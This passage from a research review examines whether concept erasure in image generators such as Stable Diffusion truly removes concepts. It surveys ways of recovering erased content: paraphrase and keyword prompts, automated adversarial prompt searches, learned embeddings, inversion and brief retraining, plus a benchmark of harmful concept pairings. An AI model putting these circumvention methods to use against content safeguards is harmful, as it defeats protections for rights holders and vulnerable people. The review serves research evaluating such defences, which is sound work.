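On average, the class survived in 81% to 84% of images with the six methods and in 10% with HGSS. An earlier method that edits prompts similarly, but finds related words by CLIP similarity, left the class in 30% of images. Adding the subtype search to that method reduced the rate to 12%. This is strong evidence for a scope gap, because HGSS doesn't change the model and so can't have removed any knowledge of cars. The improvement must come from covering more words.

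For the same reason, users who run the model themselves can leave HGSS out, so it offers little protection in that case. It also seems to suppress a lot of other content. Objects that should have survived appeared in only 30% of images, though Dai and colleagues caution that this figure isn't directly comparable with the 53% to 67% for the six methods.

### What an erasure should cover

Whether a surviving car counts as a failure depends on what the erasure was supposed to do. Some of SEE's classes are just convenient dataset headings. A parking meter is not a kind of "outdoor", and a vase is not a kind of "indoor", so it would be odd to expect erasing those words to remove the objects. The low rates for "kitchen" and "indoor" may also be misleading, because CLIP matched each picture with the class name. An edit that removed the kitchen behind a fork could lower the score even if the fork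 was still there.

The headings may also explain some of HGSS's remaining failures. Its four highest rates are for "indoor", "kitchen", "outdoor" and "accessory", where WordNet often has no link between the object and the class. "Sports" has a similar problem but a low rate. Dai and colleagues instead attribute the "indoor" and "kitchen" results to the many compound nouns in those classes, which HGSS treats cautiously so that, for example, a baseball bat doesn't count as a mammal.

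This objection doesn't apply to "vehicle", "animal", "food" or "furniture". A car is a vehicle by definition, and the six methods left all four classes recognisable in at least 87% of images. The edit fails someone who wanted a model that draws no vehicles, even if it did exactly what its objective specified. The reason for the failure affects only the remedy. A scope gap may need only a longer list of concepts to erase, and some newer methods build one automatically. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), for example, groups jays, macaws and bald eagles under "bird" and erases them together.

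Researchers don't agree on which related words an erasure should also block. The MACE paper lists "vehicle" among the synonyms that erasing "automobile" should also block, and "stag" and "doe" among those for "deer". A model that passes the paper's test for "automobile" should produce no cars when asked for a vehicle, but still draw trucks and ships when asked for them by name.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) defines more carefully what erasure should remove and what it should keep. In its benchmark, erasing "cat" should also remove kittens and tabbies but leave tigers and cheetahs, and erasing "goldfish" should leave guppies and koi. Current methods remove too little of the target and too much of what resembles it. In a test with ten objects, ESD reduced recognition of the target from 87% to 25%, but prompts with synonyms or paraphrases still succeeded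 51% of the time. Success on similar objects that should have survived fell from 85% to 66%. Erasing more names might remove more of the synonyms, but it could also do more damage to similar objects.

Broader words are even harder to block. If a developer erases "rose", the prompt "flower" may still produce a rose. Dai and colleagues point out that blocking "flower" would also suppress flowers nobody wanted to remove. A list of words can't solve this, because "flower" can produce either a rose or a tulip, and only the finished picture shows which.

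## Prompts that describe the concept without naming it

A user who can't get a zebra by name might ask for a horse with black and white stripes. This kind of request is the most direct test of recomposition that ordinary prompts allow, because it lists the parts and the model has to combine them. But most studies that leave out the target's name don't list its parts either. Their prompts use a narrower name or mention things that usually appear with the target, and a model that produces the target from those is probably drawing on what it has retained of it.

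### Paraphrases of ten everyday objects

In an early test of this kind, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, erased ten ordinary objects and animals from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrased prompts for each. They generated 150 images per target from a prompt with the plain name and another 150 from the paraphrases, and used an object detector to count how many showed the target. The table gives the rates for airplanes and the averages for all ten targets. (Forget-Me-Not is an erasure method that weakens the model's attention to the target's name.)

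| Model | Airplane, named | Airplane, paraphrased | Average, named | Average, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89% | 79% | 96% | 88% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 93% | 81% | 93% | 83% |
| Concept ablation | 78% | 67% | 89% | 80% |
| ESD | 20% | 33% | 17% | 40% |
| UCE | 35% | 58% | 17% | 42% |
| Receler | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |

Forget-Me-Not and concept ablation barely removed the objects even when the prompt named them, so their results with paraphrases add little. ESD and UCE both reduced the average rate to 17% when the prompt named the object, but only to about 40% when it used a paraphrase, nearly half the unedited model's rate.

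The paper's example of an airplane paraphrase asks for a black stealth bomber flying low over a desert. It names a kind of airplane and doesn't mention wings, engines or a tail, so it tests the scope of the erasure, much as the subtype prompts in the previous section do. Huang and colleagues explain the weakness similarly, saying that a model edited to remove "car" may still draw jeeps because nothing in the edit connects the two words. The results for automobiles fit this explanation. The models edited with ESD and UCE drew an automobile in about 80% of the images from paraphrases, perhaps because many of those prompts used the more common word "car".

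Huang and colleagues' method, Receler, covers more wordings without needing a list of them. It adds a small module after each cross-attention layer and trains it with ESD's objective. Like AdvUnlearn, it alternates this training with a search for inputs that bring the target back, and the module then learns to erase the target for those inputs too. The rate for paraphrases was 18% with the search and 26% without it. Even the full method left automobiles in 62% of the images from their paraphrases.

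According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), many erasure methods still depend too heavily on the prompts used in the edit. Some newer methods therefore define the target partly with reference pictures. Pictures can capture a target that is hard to describe, but using them may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. Erasing zebras this way, for example, might well make the model worse at generating horses.

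### How two words can produce Mario

Descriptions can also produce a target in unedited models, where it is easier to see how they work. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested 50 famous characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa, on several image generators. For each character, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of about 60 words without the name, and a list of related keywords. A vision model then judged whether the pictures showed a copyrighted character. On a sample of 200 images, its judgments matched the majority of six human raters 82.5% of the time.

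The table shows how many of the 50 characters one generator, Playground v2.5, produced on average over three runs. For the last column, the team also used the character's name as a negative prompt, which steers the picture away from that character.

| Prompt | Characters produced | With the name as a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 30 | 24 |
| 60-word description | 21 | 10 |
| 5 keywords common in captions with the name | 20 | 12 |
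| 10 curated keywords | 14 | 7 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28 | 21 |
| 50 curated keywords | 30 | 16 |

The words "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to generate Mario. The model must have supplied his red cap, moustache and blue overalls, since neither word describes them. It had learned Mario as a whole, and the two words were a cue for him. If it had assembled a new figure instead, the images would show a video-game-style plumber whose other features varied from one image to the next. He et al. point to this mismatch between a very general prompt and a very specific result.

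The choice of keywords also suggests recall. The five keywords in the table are those that appear most often with the character's name in the captions of LAION, a huge collection of web images that many generators train on. They produced almost as many characters as a 60-word description did, and more than a set of ten curated keywords did. Recall should depend on how strongly the model associates the words with the character, which it would learn from captions, while assembly should depend on how fully the prompt describes the character's appearance.

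Using the name as a negative prompt halved the number of characters that the descriptions produced, but the pictures matched the characters' general traits, such as being a cartoon mouse, as well as before. The negative prompt therefore seems to have removed something specific to the character. This evidence is weaker because steering away from "Mario" also means steering away from red caps. A prompt with 50 keywords may also be detailed enough for the model to build part of the character from the words alone. An unedited model can also recall the character, so we can't tell from its pictures which it did.

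Names were a rather fragile cue. When the team replaced one random letter in each name, the generator produced only 8 of the 50 characters, and when they replaced three, it produced one. A description doesn't depend on the spelling of a single word. DALL·E 3, which blocks requests that name these characters, still drew some of them from descriptions. An erasure that covers only the name can fail in the same way, as happened with the model that Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained on captions without the objects' names.

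A better test would start from a model that has lost the character but kept the parts. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) comes close to producing one. It trains existing erasure methods on 20 varied sets of prompts per concept, which left less resemblance to Mario than the original methods did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the remaining resemblance fell from 12.7 to 8.6 with one method and from 11.0 to 6.0 with another, while the model kept the colours and textures. If a full description of Mario's clothes then produced a plumber with a different face and build each time, that would be good evidence of assembly, whereas the same familiar Mario each time would mean that the erasure had not removed him.

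### Prompts found by automatic search

Two studies from 2026 use language models to find prompts that defeat an erasure. The first, *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), presents BEAP, in which a language model rewrites prompts in plain English using feedback from the images that the erased model produces. The team tested BEAP on five erasure methods, but used a harmless object, the golf ball, for only two, UCE and Receler. They evaluated the results with a classifier that was not used in the search.

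The UCE model drew golf balls in 88% of cases before any search and in 100% afterwards. The unedited model drew them in 98%, so this erasure had hardly worked. The Receler result is more informative because that model drew no golf balls in response to 50 ordinary prompts that named them. BEAP still succeeded in 92% of cases. In tests by Huang and colleagues, an earlier attack had recovered everyday objects from Receler in only 14% of images.

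The 92% doesn't mean that the Receler model draws golf balls readily, because each search could try up to 100 images. If every image had an independent 2.5% chance of showing a golf ball, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.025)^100 ≈ 0.92

The real chances vary, since the prompts should improve during the search, and successful searches needed about 50 images on average. Still, the figure measures whether a persistent user can get a golf ball rather than how often the model draws one.

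It is also unclear how much these prompts describe the ball itself. BEAP instructs its language model to avoid the main subject words, but a prompt without "golf ball" can still mention a fairway or a tee. A model trained on thousands of golf photographs may then add a ball because those scenes usually include one. The classifier might also label a plain white ball on short grass as a golf ball, and a model could easily compose that image even if it retained nothing about dimples.

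The other study, *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model to write prompts that help the erased model predict the noise in pictures of the target concept. One version trains separately for each picture, and a faster one learns a single strategy for all of them.

The separate version worked better on most targets. With ESD, it raised the success rate from 14% to 96% for churches, from 4% to 98% for parachutes, from 2% to 82% for garbage trucks and from 2% to 64% for tench, a fish. With Forget-Me-Not, the rate was at least 98% for all four objects. Even with AdvUnlearn, which trains a model to handle altered prompts, the rate rose from 6% to 92% for churches and from 14% to 94% for parachutes.

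Kolton and colleagues also tested the style of Vincent van Gogh. The share of images that a classifier attributed to him rose from 2% to 44% with ESD, from 12% to 74% with concept ablation, from 62% to 96% with UCE and from 2% to 74% with AdvUnlearn. The paper's abstract also mentions recovering identities, but its results don't include any faces or characters. Part of every increase comes from the scoring, which counts a success if any of several generated prompts works.

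These prompts are even less suitable than BEAP's for testing recomposition. The published example for an erased parachute still contains the word "parachute", so it is closer to the adjective prompts in the previous section than to a description. For van Gogh, the language model's plan included mentioning bold brushstrokes and a place he painted. A place name can easily cue paintings from the diffusion model's training data without describing any brushwork.

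Kolton and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that erased models keep hidden knowledge of the target. That is probably right, but the score that guides their search can't establish it. The score measures how much better the model predicts the noise in a picture with the prompt than without one. A model never trained on pictures of parachutes would also predict the noise in a parachute photograph better if the prompt mentioned bright cloth above a forest.

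### The missing control

None of these three erasure studies tested its prompts on a model trained without the target. Separating residual knowledge from recomposition would require a version of the same generator trained on all of the target's parts but not on the target itself. BEAP and ReLAPSe would also have to rerun their prompt searches on that model, because a prompt tuned to one model may not work on another.

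The experiments with filtered training data provide part of this control. The dog-only models of Sundara Rajan and colleagues almost always failed when prompted with descriptions, but they also lacked many of the parts. Their model trained on filtered web images had far more of the parts and still hardly ever drew copyrighted characters, even with optimised prompts. Creţu and colleagues likewise got nothing recognisable from descriptions of an unseen Pokémon. None of these experiments used the models that BEAP and ReLAPSe attacked, but they make residual knowledge the most likely source of most of the images those attacks recovered.

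CommonCanvas is a generator similar to Stable Diffusion 2, but its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow free reuse. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that prompts suggestive of famous characters still led it to produce close likenesses of Elsa and Harry Potter, and an Indiana Jones who looked like Harrison Ford. Its pictures resembled the characters less than Stable Diffusion 2's did, as one would expect if Stable Diffusion 2 had been trained on more images of them.

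In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) obtained pictures of SpongeBob from another version of CommonCanvas just by naming him. They regard this as a case of a model producing a character absent from its training data. Their pictures resemble earlier examples in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024).

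That is hard to believe if it means that the model built SpongeBob from parts. His name contains "sponge", "square" and "pants", but nothing about his colour, eyes or teeth. Freely licensed photographs can include toys, costumes and posters, so he may well have appeared in the training images. The text encoder and the program that wrote captions for those images are other possible sources, since both had learned from LAION's captions.

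Researchers usually treat a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal result of unlearning, but if such a model can still produce SpongeBob, matching it won't satisfy the character's owners. Alkhatib and colleagues instead propose limits on the output, such as a guarantee that infringing images appear at most 5% of the time. These limits suit someone who only wants to prevent the pictures, but anyone who wants to know why a picture appeared, and whether a better erasure would have stopped it, still needs the retrained model for comparison.

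### What words can specify

The control would be easiest to interpret for a target that words can specify fully, such as a zebra. Ordinary words can describe the horse-like body, the stripes, the short mane and the tufted tail, and any animal that has them all will pass as a zebra. A garbage truck is similar, since nobody expects a particular truck. If a model trained without zebras failed on such a description, it would be because the model couldn't combine the parts or had never learned one of them, not because the prompt was inadequate.

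Cartoon characters are harder to describe, though some have designs simple enough for words to convey much of them. He et al. note that the law often defines a character by a few distinctive features. When they wrote, the original Mickey Mouse had just left copyright in the United States, but the later version with white gloves had not. A model that could draw the original mouse and a pair of gloves might therefore compose the protected version without having been trained on it.

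A description cannot specify a particular face. Suppose a prompt covers ten features, such as nose shape and eye colour, with five options for each. That gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, descriptions. If the world's eight billion people were spread evenly among them, each description would fit about 800 people, and viewers notice much finer differences than these options capture. So if a description regularly produces one actor's face, the model must have learned that face already.

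Brushwork is similar, since "thick, swirling strokes" fits many painters besides van Gogh. A more detailed input may not be enough either. Ren and colleagues trained a generator without art, and it couldn't imitate van Gogh even after they fitted a new word embedding to his paintings. By contrast, they estimate that the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4 included more than 191 million images containing art. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models also differed in text encoder and amount of training data. But it suggests that when ReLAPSe brings back van Gogh's style, most of that style comes from paintings the model was trained on before the erasure.

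## Probes for what an edited model still knows

If an edited model still stores what it learned about zebras, generating a zebra again is not recomposition. Researchers look for stored knowledge with probes, which are tests that try to make an edited model generate the erased concept. Many probes give the model more than an ordinary prompt, such as part of a picture, a computed input or some further training. A probe that supplies more is more likely to succeed, but its success is weaker evidence of what the model had kept.

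### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguished between steering a model away from a concept and destroying the concept, and the two lead to different predictions. In what they call guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes only where the prompt steers the picture, so a model edited to erase zebras should still draw them when given another cue that leads there. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards zebras, but the edit has made pictures of zebras improbable, so the model draws something similar, perhaps a horse. No cue should make such a model draw zebras, and it will probably also draw horses and other similar things somewhat worse.

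The team tested seven erasures of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three artists' styles. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to get better at the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction, whereas gradient ascent trains the model directly to get worse at it. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the target, except in the last column, which covers unerased concepts. The unedited model scored about 78% in two of the tests.

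| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Completed after 5 steps | Completed after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
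| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with plain prompts. In the other columns, they fall into two groups. UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD mostly avoid the target concept, while the other three seem to have damaged it. This grouping is only approximate, because STEREO, one of those three, resists most of the probes but still completes a fifth of the half-finished pictures.

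### Learned embeddings

The second column uses textual inversion, which learns an embedding for an invented word and leaves the network's weights fixed. With 100 example pictures per concept, the learned word raised UCE's rate from 4.4% to 71.2%, but STEREO's only from 0% to 6.3%.

STEREO trains against embeddings of this kind, so its resistance could be specific to them. Gradient ascent resisted them even better without training against them. Compared with textual inversion, an automatic search for adversarial prompts recovered less from UCE (26.8%) but more from gradient ascent (6.5%), so a model that resists one probe may not resist another.

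Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, had already used textual inversion against seven methods, all from the first nine months of that year. With 30 example pictures per object, they raised the average recognition rate from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD and from 0.04% to 45.5% for concept ablation. Golf balls were harder to recover, with recognition rates of 28.6% for ESD and 18.6% for UCE, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model.

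Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods work like input filters, leaving the concept in the model but changing which embedding produces it. As further evidence, they showed that words learned on edited models also produced the erased style in the original model. But an edited model is a slightly altered copy of the original, so a word that assembled the style from other features would probably transfer too.

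### Parts of a picture as cues

Inpainting hides part of a picture and asks the model to fill it in. Lu and colleagues hid a square in the middle of each picture and found that the classifier still recognised the target in 62% to 69% of the pictures completed by the edited models, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These figures are much too high as a measure of what the edited models know, because the square (225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture) covered only 19% of the area. The classifier saw the whole picture, so it could recognise a church, for example, from the part that was never hidden. This explains how gradient ascent could score 61.7% here and no more than 6.5% on any other probe.

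The team also computed CLIP scores for the hidden square alone, which are more informative. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. The task-vector model, which had resisted textual inversion, filled in recognisable parts of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Even so, the surrounding image provides a lot of information, so a model that had never seen a zebra could probably continue its stripes across a gap.

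In another probe, the original model begins a picture and the edited model finishes it. UCE completed the target in 42.7% of cases when the original did the first 5 of 50 steps, and in 62.1% when it did the first 10. RECE had resisted adversarial prompts fairly well, producing the target in 7.2% of cases, but it completed 36.5% of the pictures after 5 steps by the original. Here, too, part of the target comes from outside the edited model, because the unfinished picture already contains traces of it. The results don't show whether a model with no knowledge of zebras would turn the same beginning into a zebra, a striped horse or something else.

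The last probe adds random noise after each denoising step, which moves the image further from the path set by the edit. The noise contains nothing about zebras, and the prompt contains only the name. If a zebra appears, the information about how it looks almost certainly comes from the model, so this probe gives the best evidence of residual knowledge in the table. In one example, the added noise produced a church where textual inversion and the adversarial search had both failed.

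The size of the effect is harder to judge because the team generated 24 images per prompt, at different noise settings, and kept the one with the highest CLIP score. If each image had an independent 4.4% chance of showing the target, which is UCE's ordinary rate, at least one of the 24 would show it about 66% of the time. The real chance varies between concepts, so 66% isn't a fair prediction, but the rise from 4.4% to 21.9% could come from the extra attempts rather than from the noise.

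### What thorough erasure costs

The methods that best resist the probes also do the most damage to other concepts. UCE's model drew them recognisably in 75.0% of images, compared with 52.8% for STEREO and 52.2% for gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues suggest that removing a concept more aggressively also distorts related ones.

A failed probe is harder to interpret if erasure has damaged the whole model, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the target badly. General damage can't be the whole explanation, since STEREO's accuracy on other concepts is about 30% lower than UCE's, while its accuracy with a learned embedding is 91% lower. But the damage may be worst for the concepts closest to the target, which the model would need for recomposition. If erasing zebras also spoils horses, the model can neither retrieve a stored zebra nor compose one from related concepts, and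 we can't tell from a failed probe which of the two abilities mattered.

The team also watched what replaced the target as they strengthened each edit. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one substitute, as expected if the edit destroys the concept, while those edited with ESD produced more varied pictures. The team warns that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes.

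### What a learned embedding can teach

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion to let people add their own belongings to a generator, such as a favourite toy or an unusual mug, rather than to find memories in it. Three to five pictures were enough to learn a word for the object, and the model could then put the object in new scenes or draw it in another style.

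That particular mug was presumably not in the model's training data. The model could already generate mugs, colours and shapes, and the learned embedding specified a combination of them. An embedding can capture more detail than a written description. When Gal and colleagues asked people to describe the objects in up to 30 words, the captions left out details such as the colour pattern of a teapot. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding consists of 768 numbers, which the program can adjust very finely. A zebra that returns through a learned embedding could therefore be a case of recomposition, with the embedding serving as an unusually precise description.

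Pham and colleagues ran two checks for this problem. In the first, they applied textual inversion to four film characters in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. It worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear many times in the LAION-5B image collection, than for Gwen Stacy, who appears rarely, or Spider-Man 2099, whom they couldn't find there. In the second, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without zeros. Textual inversion produced worse zeros from that model than from the other.

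The second check makes the comparison that a test of recomposition needs, but on a very small scale. A zero is a closed loop, and the other model had seen loops in 6, 8 and 9, so it had something to build from. However, the paper shows both checks only as sample pictures, without success rates, so we can see that textual inversion worked worse on unfamiliar concepts, but not how much of the recovery from erased models it could explain.

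Textual inversion with van Gogh's paintings worked on Stable Diffusion but failed on Ren and colleagues' art-free generator. A learned embedding seems able to teach a model a new variety of something familiar, such as a mug, but not something far from its training data. If so, recovering van Gogh's style through textual inversion is fairly good evidence that an edited model still knows it. Recovering a zebra is much weaker evidence, because a zebra differs from a horse mainly in its coat.

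The same method, textual inversion, brought back the target in 71.2% of images from the UCE model but 0.6% from the gradient ascent model. The example pictures can't be enough on their own, so UCE must have kept something that gradient ascent destroyed. That could be knowledge of the target itself or of the parts from which the embedding assembled it.

### Searching for the starting noise

Some probes search for the random noise from which the edited model would generate a given picture, instead of learning a word. The usual technique, called inversion, runs the denoising steps backwards from the picture to the noise. The researcher then runs the model forwards from that noise and checks whether it reproduces the picture.

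Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, did this for nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes and tench. All the edited models could reproduce pictures of their targets closely. To find out whether the noise was of a kind the model might plausibly start from, the team compared it with the noise for unrelated photographs. They calculated how improbable each starting noise was and measured how far these values lay from those of ordinary random noise:

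relative distance = (distance for target pictures) / (distance for unrelated pictures)

A value of 1 means the model can reach the target as naturally as it reaches anything else. A successful erasure should give a high value, such as the 43 in one of the paper's illustrations. The highest value in the main test was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one. In a further test, the team found at least ten quite different starting noises for each of five pictures per concept, so blocking a single one wouldn't help.

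Whether this counts as memory depends on the definition. Rusanovsky and colleagues say that a model remembers a picture if it can generate it, whether through training or generalisation. By that definition, a recomposed zebra is also a memory. However, the starting noise supplied by the probe contains 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it has room for the whole picture.

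In one example, the team cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model from which churches had been erased. The model reproduced the scrambled picture, even though nobody would expect it to have stored such an image. The reproduction was less accurate than that of the original picture and started from less probable noise.

Reconstructing an erased concept through inversion does not prove that a model still knows it. *TINA* (2026), which introduced a more accurate inversion method that uses an empty prompt, had called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. A few months later, the same team applied inversion to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing (*TINA+*; Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Standard inversion still "recovered" van Gogh's style in 48% of cases and Taylor Swift's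 face in 86%. The original TINA method did so in 60% and 88%.

To see how this can happen, imagine a network that always predicts zero noise. Each backward step then multiplies the compressed picture by a number slightly below 1, and each forward step divides by the same number. The supposed noise is just a faint copy of the picture, and the network contributes nothing. TINA+ therefore checks the size of the numbers along the way. If z₀ is the compressed picture, D the quantity of numbers in it, and a_t a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the picture, the sum of squares at step t should be about

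a_t‖z₀‖² + (1 − a_t)D

TINA+ penalises a path on which the sum falls more than ten standard deviations below this value. It also skips the first tenth of the backward steps by adding ordinary random noise to the picture. With both changes, the random network no longer produced any recognisable images of Taylor Swift or van Gogh in 50 attempts each.

Averaged over eight erasure methods, TINA+ recovered churches in 89.5% of cases, parachutes in 88.5%, garbage trucks in 79.3% and tench in 75%. STEREO had reduced the success rates of five text-based attacks on these objects to 10% or less, but TINA+ still recovered them in 66% to 80% of cases. On PixArt, a transformer-based generator, TINA+ recovered 42 of 50 parachutes after erasure with ESD.

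A random network is an easy control to pass, however, because it can't draw anything. A harder test would be to run TINA+ on a well-trained generator that had been trained on images of cloth, ropes and sky but not parachutes. The results for churches are suspiciously uniform, with seven of the eight methods between 90% and 94%. All seven may have left the model's knowledge of churches intact, as Xiang and colleagues believe, or the probe may mostly measure whether a model can still draw detailed pictures.

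*VisualErase*, a newer erasure method that the same team published that autumn (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), counts against the second reading. It pairs each picture of the target with an edited copy that lacks it, then trains the model to move from the first towards the second, both with the prompt and without. TINA+ recovered van Gogh's style in 76% of cases from the unedited model, 46% from STEREO and none from VisualErase. For Taylor Swift's face, the rate was 94% with STEREO and 6% with VisualErase. The VisualErase model for van Gogh kept nearly normal image quality, scoring 14.7 on a standard measure where lower is better, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model and 15.8 for STEREO. So a model can produce good images and still resist TINA+, and robustness may reduce image quality less than the earlier results suggested.

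It's less clear that VisualErase destroys the knowledge. TINA+ works through the model's predictions for an empty prompt, and VisualErase trains those predictions. TINA+ still succeeded in 66% of cases when Xiang and colleagues trained only the predictions with a prompt, but in just 2% when they trained only the empty-prompt predictions. The method may therefore have blocked this particular attack. It also withstood learned embeddings, but the seven attacks tested don't include retraining, and none of the targets was an everyday object. The quality scores come from ordinary captions, which would hardly reveal damage to the model's rendering of styles similar to van Gogh's.

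### Brief retraining

A stronger intervention is to change the weights again and see how quickly the target returns. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried this on ten objects erased with ESD and UCE, using two methods. One reverses the ESD objective and trains for about 200 steps. The other uses 500 steps of DreamBooth, a common technique for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures.

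| Erased with | Before retraining | Reversed ESD | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The unedited model scored 74.9%, so reversing ESD fully restored the objects, on average. Restoring cassette players took about six minutes with the reversed objective and four with DreamBooth, on a single consumer graphics card.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erasures suppressed the concepts without removing them. Fast relearning alone can't establish this, since Stable Diffusion also learned an entirely new Pokémon from 200 pictures. Liu and Zhang note the paradox that any good personalisation technique will also undo erasures, but they didn't retrain a model that had never known the objects. DreamBooth's results also depend on more than what the model retained, since in the UCE model it lowered the rate for golf balls from 68.5% to 15%.

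The reversed objective uses no new photographs, so it would be the more convincing test if its target predictions came from the edited model itself. The paper's formula leaves unclear whether they come from that model or the original. If they come from the original, which can still generate the objects, the edited model may simply be copying it.

### Comparisons that could separate memory from composition

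The clearest test would again compare the edited model with one trained on the same data minus the zebras. Both models would get the same help from the probe, such as the same example pictures or 50 steps of retraining.

Pham and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits has nearly this design but doesn't include an erased model. The art-free generator is a better test for van Gogh's style, though not an exact match for Stable Diffusion. The filtered and unfiltered web-image models that Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained would be good candidates for a larger version.

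Another comparison takes less work because it needs only the edited model. A researcher could draw an animal that doesn't exist, such as a horse with blue spirals, and teach it to the model in the same way as the zebra. If the model needs 50 pictures for the spiral horse and 5 for the zebra, it has probably retained something about zebras. Rusanovsky and colleagues made a similar comparison with their unrelated photographs, but those show familiar things, so they can't test how the probe behaves with something the model has never learned. The scrambled church can test this, but it is a single picture and has little in common with a new animal.

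A third approach would withhold some of the target's details. The example pictures could show only the striped bodies of zebras, with the heads and tails cropped out, so that a zebra's mane and tail in the results could come only from the model. Inpainting comes closest to this because it hides part of the picture, but Lu and colleagues scored the hidden area for its general resemblance to the target, not for particular details that could not be inferred from the visible part.

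## Harm that exists only in a combination of permitted concepts

Some unwanted pictures combine concepts that a developer would not want to erase individually. Children and amusement arcades are both permitted subjects, but people may read a picture of a child in an arcade as underage gambling. Erasing "child" or "arcade" would prevent that picture, but also many harmless ones. A model that keeps both concepts can produce the picture by placing two familiar things in the same scene, which is one of the easier combinations for a diffusion model.

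TwoHamsters, a benchmark from 2026, measures how often image generators produce such pictures. It covers pairs of concepts that are safe separately and unsafe together. Let G(c) be the model's picture of concept c, let c₁ + c₂ stand for a request for both concepts, and let U be 1 for an unsafe picture and 0 for a safe one. A pair meets the condition if

U(G(c₁)) = 0 and U(G(c₂)) = 0, but U(G(c₁ + c₂)) = 1

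The prompt needs no disguise or clever wording, because an ordinary request for both things is enough.

A harmful combination is little more than its parts in one picture, so a model can be expected to compose it, whereas it is uncertain whether a model can build a zebra from its parts. Erasing stored knowledge more thoroughly wouldn't prevent this composition. But the benchmark doesn't show that models can combine things they have never seen together, because photographs of children in arcades are common and the training data probably includes some.

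### Telling a safe model from a clumsy one

The benchmark has 51 pairs in six categories, about 20,000 prompts, and results for 30 models. An automated judge scores the images using CLIP's image encoder and three small classifiers, one for each concept in the pair and one for the type of harm. The concept classifiers are right more than 98% of the time. To check the judgments of harm, three experts rated 500 of the benchmark's images on a five-point scale, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83. On 500 images from another dataset, with combinations the judge had not been trained on, the correlation was only 0.49. The judge is therefore fairly reliable for the benchmark's own pairs, but not for harmful combinations in general.

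A model can avoid an unsafe combination just by drawing badly. If it leaves out the arcade, nobody will see gambling, but the model hasn't recognised or refused anything. Suppose that both concepts appear in a share a of the pictures, and that the model avoids the unsafe meaning in a share d of those. Its overall success rate is then

(1 − a) + a × d

A model that draws both concepts 60% of the time and has no defence would score 40%. A user who generated two pictures with it would have an 84% chance of getting both concepts in at least one of them. TwoHamsters therefore also reports d, the conditional defence rate, which counts only pictures that show both concepts.

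FLUX.1 draws both concepts in 99.35% of pictures, and only 0.93% of those avoid the unsafe meaning. Counting pictures with a concept missing as safe raises the overall rate to 1.57%, and those pictures account for about two fifths of it. Older models looked safer in the study's first version, which scored all the pictures together. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the unsafe meaning in 41% of cases, SDXL in 17% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 3%. Much of this apparent safety came from failing to draw both concepts. The team describes a conflict between following instructions and safety, but a model offers little protection if it is safe only because it leaves out part of the prompt.

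The conditional rate also has a weakness. To score well, a model must draw both the child and the arcade without suggesting gambling, for example by showing the child walking past the entrance with a parent. When a pair is offensive simply because both things appear together, an inoffensive image may be almost impossible, so some of the near-zero scores result from the choice of pairs.

Commercial systems did little better when they worked from text alone. OpenAI's GPT-image-2 had a conditional defence rate of 4.2%. The rate rose to 22.8% when the system merged two harmless images and to 26.9% when it edited one concept into a picture of the other. Qwen-Image's rates for the same three tasks were 7.5%, 24.7% and 29.9%, respectively.

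### Erasing a pair and keeping its members

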